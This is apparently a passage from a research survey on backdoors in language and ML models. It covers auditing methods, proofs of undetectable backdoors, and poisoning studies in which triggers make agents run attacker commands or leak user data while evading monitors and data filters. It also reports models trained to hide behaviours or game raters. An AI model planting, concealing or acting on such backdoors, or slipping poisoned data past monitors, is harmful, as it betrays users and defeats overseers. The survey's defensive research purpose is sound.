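A more basic difficulty before deployment is that a probe detects a backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger. The same is true of Watch the Weights, a 2026 method that monitors activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model most. It stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1%, but it can flag only behaviour that occurs in the traffic it monitors.

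### Asking a classifier for its reasons

An auditor with only black-box access can ask a language model to explain its answers. Liu and Zou (2026) did this in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* with language models that classify texts. The auditor asks for a label and a short reason for it, then checks whether the reason reflects the text. If a trigger forced the label, the stated reason may have little to do with the text.

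Their score, Groundedness Drift, is

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂).

G₁ is the share of meaningful words in the summary that also occur in the text. G₂ measures how similar the summary is to the closest clause, giving more weight to rarer words. If six of a summary's eight meaningful words occur in the text and G₂ is 0.6, D is 0.25. The auditor uses 256 clean examples to set a threshold for each label, and sends any higher-scoring input for review.

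Liu and Zou tested two seven-billion-parameter models on five datasets with four kinds of backdoor. Without the check, almost every triggered input got the attacker's label. The check let through at most 1.9% of these attacks in 37 of the 40 combinations, and wrongly flagged no more than 3.7% of clean inputs. In the worst combination, on a news dataset, it let through 50% of attacks, though the same kind of backdoor succeeded only 1% of the time with the other model.

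The attackers in these tests had trained only the labels the models gave, not the explanations. When Liu and Zou also trained one of the models to give plausible explanations on the news dataset, the check missed 69% to 92% of attacks, even with the threshold loosened to flag 10% of clean inputs. Adding questions about whether the quoted evidence alone supported the label reduced this share to between 46% and 63%, which is still far too high for an automatic filter. The compromised model itself answers these questions, so its answers can't establish why it chose the label.

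The bank could use this check only if its supplier offered a classifier that explains its decisions in words. Like a probe, the check screens individual inputs, so it would be more useful once applications start arriving than before deployment.

### Blind auditing exercises

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. In a blind exercise, auditors look for a behaviour that someone else has hidden, and they cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal this. Three teams found the hidden objective. In another exercise that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

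In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audits. They gave each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

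| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up prompts in which the suspect writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated safety audit | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the suspect more honest | 22.3% |

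The three best tools need no access to activations. Tools that do need it raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on those most strongly trained not to confess. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations.

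Sometimes the agent had the evidence and did not use it. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable model might do better with the same tools.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at a particular company, and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no tool that used activations helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at that company. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

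Other behaviours in AuditBench, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, so the overall success rate probably overstates how often the agent would find a backdoor. Every model tested also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

*ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark specifically for backdoors, with about 800 models of one billion to 70 billion weights. It scores defences on whether they recover the planted trigger. Three gradient-based searches never recovered it and instead found strings that worked as general jailbreaks. Another method, which ranked candidate strings by how often they produced the payload, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but it requires both a way to recognise the payload and a candidate list that includes the trigger.

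### How realistic the planted backdoors are

All of these results come from models that researchers altered, and there is no confirmed real attack on a model's weights to compare them with. Many of the planted backdoors were probably easier to find than a careful attacker's would be. Poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues, and 40% in Kumar's, where smaller shares had not worked in such a small model. If an attacker mixed a few poisoned examples into a large and useful fine-tuning set, the largest changes in the weights would mostly reflect the useful examples, and the backdoor could rank far down the auditor's list. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly its rank would fall.

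An attacker cannot reduce the share of poisoned data indefinitely. Antoun and colleagues also examined Apertus, a family of models whose original training data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. In early tests, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, perhaps because there were so few poisoned examples.

But a very small share of training examples with a trigger can be enough to create a backdoor. In the data mixture used to train the language-switching models, only about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, and the backdoors worked up to 99% of the time. These backdoors also entered during the original training, so an auditor has no earlier clean version to compare the models with.

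## What the proofs of undetectable backdoors establish

The tests described so far miss some backdoors. Better tests would presumably miss fewer, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects, provided certain computational problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs cover particular kinds of model and access, which limits what a buyer can conclude from them.

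### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues also use a bank's loan classifier as their example. The firm that trains it keeps a secret key, which lets the firm work out a slight change to any application that makes the classifier approve it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

Their definition compares two procedures for making a model. The honest procedure, Train, returns a clean model. The supplier's procedure, Backdoor, returns a backdoored model and its key. A test A examines a model and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

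|P(A flags a model from Backdoor) − P(A flags a model from Train)| ≤ negl(n).

The left side is the gap between the test's detection rate and its false-positive rate. The security parameter n sets the size of the problem, as key length does in encryption. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. For large n, an efficient test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models also flags almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so its result gives the buyer almost no information.

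A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only query the model can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for efficient tests that receive the full model, including its weights. In both cases the backdoored model must be about as accurate as a clean one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would expose the backdoor.

### The 2022 theorems

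The black-box theorem covers every procedure for training a classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagree. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

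The white-box theorem covers a much narrower group of models, networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The training procedure fills the hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. A dishonest supplier replaces the random numbers with others that look random, and otherwise follows the honest procedure on the prescribed data. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even if the tester also has the training data and the numbers the supplier used.

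Both theorems use proof by reduction, which shows that anyone who could do one task could also do another. In the white-box case, the other task is to tell a list of truly random numbers from a list with a hidden pattern. Suppose a tester has an efficient backdoor detector and receives a list of unknown origin. The tester uses the list as the random numbers for training and runs the detector on the resulting model, which is clean if the list was truly random and backdoored if it contained the pattern. If both kinds of list were equally likely, a detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones would identify the list correctly 55% of the time, and cryptographers would count even that small edge over guessing as a break.

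Goldwasser and colleagues believe the task is hard because of its link to lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that an efficient way to spot the hidden pattern would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for finding unusually short distances between the points of any lattice, and nobody knows of such an algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for another type of single-layer network, which relies on a different hard problem.

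The white-box backdoor's key is a fixed change that works on every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover it. The black-box backdoor does not have this weakness. If the bank found one fraudulent application and knew what the applicant had first written, it could reproduce the attack, but only after the fraud had happened.

### A statistical version for deeper networks

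In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a white-box theorem for networks with many layers. It has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m of outputs, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Numbers that are close together when they enter these layers stay fairly close, and numbers that are far apart stay fairly far apart.
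- Each input consists of whole numbers from a limited range, as in a digital image.

Every efficient training procedure for such networks has a backdoored counterpart that differs only in how it generates the first layer. The total variation distance between the two kinds of model is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate that any test could achieve, however long it ran. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this bound is about 0.1, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones.

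The bound on detection does not depend on any computational problem being hard. A fast method for solving lattice problems would undermine the 2022 white-box proof, but not this bound. Bogdanov and colleagues assume hardness only to show that outsiders cannot find inputs that work as well as the supplier's.

The newer result is weaker in one respect, because a gap of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the 2022 sense. The team shows that a simple, fast test achieves a gap of roughly √(m/n), but the evidence from one model is faint. By the team's formulas, a buyer would need about 200 models of the size in the example, all backdoored, before the combined signal reached one standard error.

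When the honest and dishonest training procedures are statistically close, they produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities, so a given set of weights could have come from either. An honestly trained network of this kind also contains pairs of inputs that would serve as a backdoor, but nobody can find them. A dishonest supplier knows where one set of them is, so whether a model has a backdoor depends mainly on what its supplier knows, which even a perfect examination of the weights cannot establish.

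This backdoor gives its owner limited power. For any input, the owner can produce a different input that gets almost the same output, which could cause a false match in a system that compares images. The theorem does not show that the owner can choose the output, and the team leaves stronger forms of control as an open question.

### The argument against certification

The case against certifying a model from outside combines these theorems with some assumptions about the sale. It has four premises:

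1. The supplier controlled how the training ran, including its random numbers.
2. The hardness assumption holds.
3. The delivered model belongs to a class that one of the theorems covers.
4. The buyer sees only the finished model.

If all four premises are true, any efficient test that passes 90% of clean models in the class also passes about 90% of the backdoored ones. For the 2026 theorem, the two rates may differ by the small gap described above. The buyer could avoid backdoors by rejecting every model, but no certificate could separate the safe models from the unsafe ones. This conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over how often they are true.

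A supplier normally controls the training, but a buyer can sometimes take away part of that control. Goldwasser and colleagues consider requiring the supplier to prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those numbers is enough to plant the white-box backdoors in their paper. The buyer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly.

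Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. The approach also suits a buyer who only rents computing power and can specify the training procedure in advance. A bank that hires a specialist firm for its expertise cannot easily specify the procedure, because choosing it is part of the firm's job. Alam and Saalmann (2026) add in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from a lecture at MIT, that these cryptographic methods cannot stop a supplier from running the agreed procedure correctly on poisoned data.

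**The hardness assumption.** The theorems assume that certain problems are hard to solve, but nobody has proved this, and a new algorithm could show that it is false. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that was much faster than earlier methods on very large problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure of module lattices, which several US encryption standards use. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, with either ordinary or quantum computers.

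The undetectability proofs rely on problems about arbitrary lattices, which lack that structure, so the new algorithm doesn't affect them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group says other findings in the same release strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography on unstructured lattices, so this premise looks, if anything, slightly safer than before. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

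The black-box theorem needs only one-way functions, so it would still hold even if there were a fast attack on every lattice. If an assumption failed, the proof that relies on it would no longer rule out a practical detector, but buyers would not immediately have one.

The premise about the class of model is the easiest to challenge. The black-box theorem covers any classifier, but it guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable only to a tester who can't read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who examines the network may be able to tell it has a backdoor, since they made no attempt to disguise the part that checks signatures. A buyer with the weights could therefore reject the model, but still could not find an input that sets off the backdoor, because reading the weights does not help anyone forge a signature. A tester who reports a problem only after finding a working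 trigger would therefore miss the backdoor.

The white-box theorems don't apply to most models that companies buy, because both theorems need a random layer that stays fixed, and training normally adjusts every layer. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. The 2026 theorem also excludes most complete classifiers, because reducing many numbers to a few class scores discards differences that the second condition requires the later layers to keep. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothes into lists of numbers for comparison.

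That demonstration also shows how little a theorem about large sizes may guarantee for a particular network. The first layer reduced 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57. The bound multiplies this by unknown constants, and a bound of that size rules out very few detectors. The team leaves the exact distance for particular networks to future work. It suspects, but has not proved, that stronger backdoors may escape every practical test even though a test with unlimited time could expose them.

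The 2022 results also depend on input size, because the input must be large enough to hold the cryptographic material. An image or a long document is large enough, but a loan application with a few dozen short fields may not be. The paper gives no minimum size for real products.

An undetectable backdoor may give its owner no advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what its owner can achieve with the best that any efficient outsider can achieve, so the key helps only if the strength is above 1. They report that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 has a strength below 1, which means that an outsider without the key can efficiently find more effective adversarial examples than the owner gets from the backdoor. The theorem that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but a buyer of such a model should worry more about its ordinary weaknesses,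 which adversarial testing can find.

The 2026 backdoor does not have this flaw. In tests on a single layer, the supplier's input brought the output to within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, while the best of three search methods got no closer than 0.03. The backdoors in these tests were much stronger than those the theorem covers, so the proof of statistical closeness does not apply to them.

Other researchers are extending the proofs to more kinds of models. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some neural networks and language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical and that even the models without backdoors in that work must contain scrambled code. They also describe two 2026 results on image classifiers, by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues,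 which cover models closer to those in real use but rest on different assumptions. A buyer should therefore not assume that ordinary models will remain outside the scope of such proofs.

The 2022 white-box backdoor stays hidden even from a buyer who has the training data and a full list of the random numbers used in training, because those numbers look random. The buyer also needs evidence of how the supplier generated them. The proofs don't rule out defenses that work without determining whether the model has a backdoor, such as adding noise to inputs during use or removing a possible backdoor without first looking for it. A buyer who keeps monitoring the model after deployment also sees the actual inputs, which makes detection easier.

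### No general test, but many detectable backdoors

The theorems show that, for the models they cover, every efficient test fails on some backdoors, but they do not rule out detecting others. The TrojAI detectors often distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an AUC over 0.9. This is consistent with the theorems because most of those backdoors came from ordinary poisoning, and nobody had built them to satisfy a cryptographic definition.

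Goldwasser and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. They summarise their findings by writing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but for a tester with the weights, their proofs support this only for specific training methods. They also recommend that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party should assume the risk of a backdoor. This advice is easier to defend. It holds even if most backdoors are easy to find, because the buyer doesn't know which kind the supplier would use.

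None of these proofs covers a backdoor made by fine-tuning a coding model on poisoned examples. Such a backdoor may be hard to find in practice, but a better scanner could find it. For the backdoors the proofs do cover, no scanner that reads only the finished model can overcome the theorems' limits on detection, as long as the assumptions hold. Buyers therefore have reason to pay for better tests, but a clean result cannot certify that a model is free of backdoors.

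### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the easier task of judging a single input. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
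4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can read the whole function, and a class of functions is defendable if the defender nearly always wins the game. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker free to choose it could make the two cases look the same. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the game favours the defender. A long random string comes close to meeting the game's condition, but a trigger selected to suit a particular model may not.

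For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for a constant factor. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If d is 10 million, dε is 10 and the defender can do no better than guess.

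The defender wins by relearning the function from a small sample of ordinary inputs and the suspect function's answers to them, then checking what the new function predicts for the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Since the samples rarely include any answer that the attacker changed, the vote usually gives the answer from before the attacker's change, and a disagreement with the suspect function exposes the trigger.

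Defending against a backdoor can take an impractical amount of time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size. A large enough neural network can imitate any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no fast method can protect every network, even when the defender has the input containing the trigger.

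Some simpler models are much easier to defend. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Suppose the honest and backdoored trees each have at most 1,000 branches, and their answers differ on no more than one in 2⁴⁰ of all inputs, or about one in a trillion. The trigger must then go through at least 40 tests in the two trees combined, and so at least 20 in one of them. A random input goes through 20 or more tests in the honest tree with a probability of at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. A defender who flags any input that goes through 20 or more tests will therefore catch at least 99.9% of triggers and wrongly flag at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs. This calculation assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is not true of loan applications.

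The result for circuits might not hold if the defender knew more about how the model was built. In the example Christiano and colleagues use to prove the result, a defender who had the original secret from the construction could easily recognise the trigger. They suggest studying games in which the defender knows more about the training, but do not yet know whether this would make a fast defence possible in general.

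### Backdoors planted through labels

A person who can only poison data has less control than a supplier who generates the random numbers or edits the weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko proved in October 2026 that poisoning alone cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection. A backdoor would have this protection if an attacker could train a model to follow a hidden rule for which inputs are triggers, but no efficient defender could reconstruct the rule from labelled examples of triggers and other inputs.

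Suppose the attacker labels 10,000 examples according to the rule, and ordinary training on them produces a model that shows the payload on new triggers and not on other inputs. Anyone can use this model to classify inputs by checking whether the payload appears, so the model has learned the rule from 10,000 labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and expect an equally accurate classifier. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot train it into a model either, and the backdoor does not work.

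A secret key does not change the proof's conclusion, because a defender with full access can read the key if it is in the input, and otherwise the key can affect the model only through the labels. The proof does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised using the key. It also does not cover tampering with the random numbers or the weights, which is how the known cryptographic backdoors work.

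Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. One experiment compared two secret rules on lists of 16 numbers. The first rule used a single secret position, which is easy to learn, and the second combined all 16 positions using secret multipliers, which is very hard to learn. Another experiment used published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice. The table shows how well each side separated new triggers from other inputs after training on 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%.

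| Hidden rule | Backdoored model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 positions | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Three published attacks | 79% to 90% | 80% to 88% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. No backdoor in the experiments both worked well for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

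This result helps defenders only if they have many inputs correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers, which a buyer can rarely obtain before deployment. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing a rule from such examples, not detecting that a model has a backdoor or finding the first trigger.

One experiment used a trigger-inversion scanner to obtain the examples. The hidden rule required up to ten particular strings to appear together. When the rule required one or two strings, the scanner's examples worked as well as perfectly labelled ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within the limit of 10,000 examples. The scanner was also given the payload, which a buyer would not know in advance.

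The examples are more likely to come from an investigation after an attack, and the defender may need many of them. For the rule based on one secret position, a defender with 1,000 triggers reached only 67% to 79% accuracy. A bank facing a similar rule would have to identify more than a thousand fraudulent applications before it could reliably recognise the next one.

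## Models trained on data from outside

An organisation that trains its own model controls the code, the random numbers and the weights, so no supplier can tamper with them. But hardly any organisation produces all of its own training data, and someone who poisons the data from outside can put a backdoor in the model. Kaneko's result implies that an attacker who can only label training examples cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection.

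### Where outside data comes from

Language models first learn from huge collections of web text, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment can add to this text. Reese and colleagues point out that some large datasets are stored in pieces on many servers. Whoever gains control of one server can replace its piece, even after others have checked the dataset.

Later stages of training use smaller, more expensive datasets. Companies buy some of these, as the bank would if it trained a loan classifier in-house on other lenders' records. They also pay contractors to write and rate answers, and one of those contractors could be an attacker. Some companies also train models on their users' reactions. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), attackers could manipulate this feedback to gradually shift a model's behaviour without breaking into any internal system.

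Many developers also train on the outputs of other models, which cost less than examples written by people. For agents, these outputs are recorded sessions, which contain what an agent read at each step and what it did next. A session recorded on the open web therefore includes text written by strangers.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them seemed to require an impractical number of documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight,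 with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and ran each combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

After the trigger, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, a harmless payload that the team could measure without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

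The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor still worked about equally well in both. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

An owner therefore cannot rely on a large dataset to dilute the poison, and a larger dataset makes the poison harder to find. Suppose 250 of 250 million documents are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would need to read about three million for a 95% chance.

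The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple payload and to models with up to 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, and whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In an experiment with a different payload, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

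Hu, Hu and colleagues took up both questions a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model in three further stages, using only clean data, to work as a command-line agent. The payload was a command that would run a program chosen by the attacker on the user's computer.

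The backdoor survived all three stages. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. The attack succeeded on 93% of prompts for the largest model when the trigger was something a user's own request might naturally contain. It succeeded on about 10% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would encounter it. This way of counting makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, an average success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce the 93% figure, so even a tester who knew the trigger could miss the payload by trying a prompt once.

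Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and the finished agents never produced the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. Testing straight after pretraining would not have helped either, because the backdoor rarely showed before the model had learned the format in which users would address it. The clean examples in the next training stage taught it that format, and the backdoor then became active.

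These results also suggest that 250 documents are too few for a payload of this kind. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the study does not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

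It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the study by Hu and colleagues, success with the natural trigger rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as the models grew. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), using planted text that favoured one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. The results may differ because the bias had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning could act on it directly, whereas clean data rarely activates a backdoor whose trigger it does not contain.

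### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect that they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it on open-weight models. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although no example mentioned animals.

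Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes an unrelated word more likely. Such links would differ between base models, which would fit this finding.

The experiment shows that inspecting another model's outputs before training on them may not be enough, because no reader could find a preference for cats in a list of numbers. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's reduces this particular risk, but the teacher can still pass on anything its answers state openly.

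Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It was weak or absent when the adapter they trained was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. These results may not apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them.

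The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, in 13% when it had none, and in 1% when it had a different one. The system prompt therefore worked much like a trigger. A tester who used a different system prompt would have concluded that the student had learned nothing unusual.

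### Recorded agent sessions

Suppose the software company stops downloading edited models and fine-tunes its own coding agent on recorded sessions. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a study from the company ServiceNow, examined three ways such a project could acquire a backdoor. An attacker could supply poisoned sessions, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or control only a web page or tool that an agent uses while someone records it. In each case, the attacker aimed to make the finished agent leak users' information when a trigger appeared.

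All three routes worked. In one set of customer-service tasks, adding 100 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97%. With 80 the rate was 1%, and with 40 it was zero. Because the rise is so steep, removing most of the poison may eliminate the backdoor or barely weaken it, depending on how much is left. The poisoned agents completed their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data.

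In the third route, a brief attack on a teacher model leaves a lasting weakness in the student model trained on its sessions. Before training, an instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's output misled the student in 41% of web tasks and 17% of customer-service tasks. After the student trained on sessions in which its teacher had obeyed such instructions, the rates rose to 92% and 100%, even though the attacker never had access to the training data.

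A backdoor in the base model still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Boisvert and colleagues also tried Watch the Weights, the monitoring method that had caught most triggered requests with few false alarms in earlier tests. It caught every triggered task, but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in one benchmark and all of them in the other. The team had set the method's alarm threshold using data that differed somewhat from the tasks, which a company with a new agent might also have to do.

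In their November 2026 account, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft likewise treat both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as dangers to coding agents. A company that checks only the models it downloads would therefore miss any poisoned datasets it uses.

### Screening the data

Data screening means running a program over the training examples and discarding those that look harmful or low-quality. False alarms matter less here than in scanning models. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of 250 million documents discards 2.5 million of them, which the owner can usually do without, whereas rejecting a sound model may end a project.

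Missed examples matter more. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly every poisoned document. Those in their study included ordinary prose on many subjects, with no distinctive format for a filter to recognise.

Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text survives the filters that developers already use. They avoided posting anything online, and instead replaced real comments in saved copies of web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections, and 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. The owner's filters then removed pages with strange formatting, too little English or low quality, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. The chance that a planted comment on a random page reaches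 the training data is the product of these figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The filters removed most of the planted text without detecting that it was planted. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a planted comment is more likely to pass if the rest of the page is well written. No planted text in advertisements got through, because the crawler's plain text left it out.

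Language models that screen for harmful content did little better on agent sessions. Boisvert and colleagues tested four of them on poisoned customer-service examples. The best caught 8%, and all four flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones. One flagged 52% of the clean examples, apparently because customer-service records contain many addresses and card numbers. These were general safety filters, not designed to find backdoors, and the leak looked like a normal use of an approved tool. On web sessions that contained the attacker's hidden instructions, one filter caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. But it missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and 225 had been enough to produce some effect in another test.

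Attackers can also practise getting data past a filter. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that a Claude model, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned. Training a test model on one dataset alone may not show that the dataset is safe either, because poison that has little effect by itself might have a stronger effect when mixed with other data.

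Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison from strange-looking text, such as gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting is meant to preserve a text's meaning, so it will tend to preserve poison that is part of that meaning.

### Deduplication and source records

Deduplication removes repeated documents. It works against an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times, but not against one who varies the wording, which is easy to do with a language model. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step to their filters, it did not change how much planted text survived.

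A source record shows where each part of a dataset came from, when someone collected it and what they did to it afterwards. If a vendor turned out to be dishonest, the bank could use these records to drop all of that vendor's data, where it might otherwise have to discard the whole dataset. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that such records improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

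Records of where training data came from can be accurate but still misleading. A record may correctly list a respected news site as the source of a page, even though an anonymous visitor wrote the comment at the bottom. For a recorded agent session, it may list the company's own agent as the author of every action and omit the web page whose instructions the agent followed. To be useful, a record has to identify each individual contributor, which is realistic for purchased loan data but much harder for a web crawl.

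### Searching the data and retraining without a source

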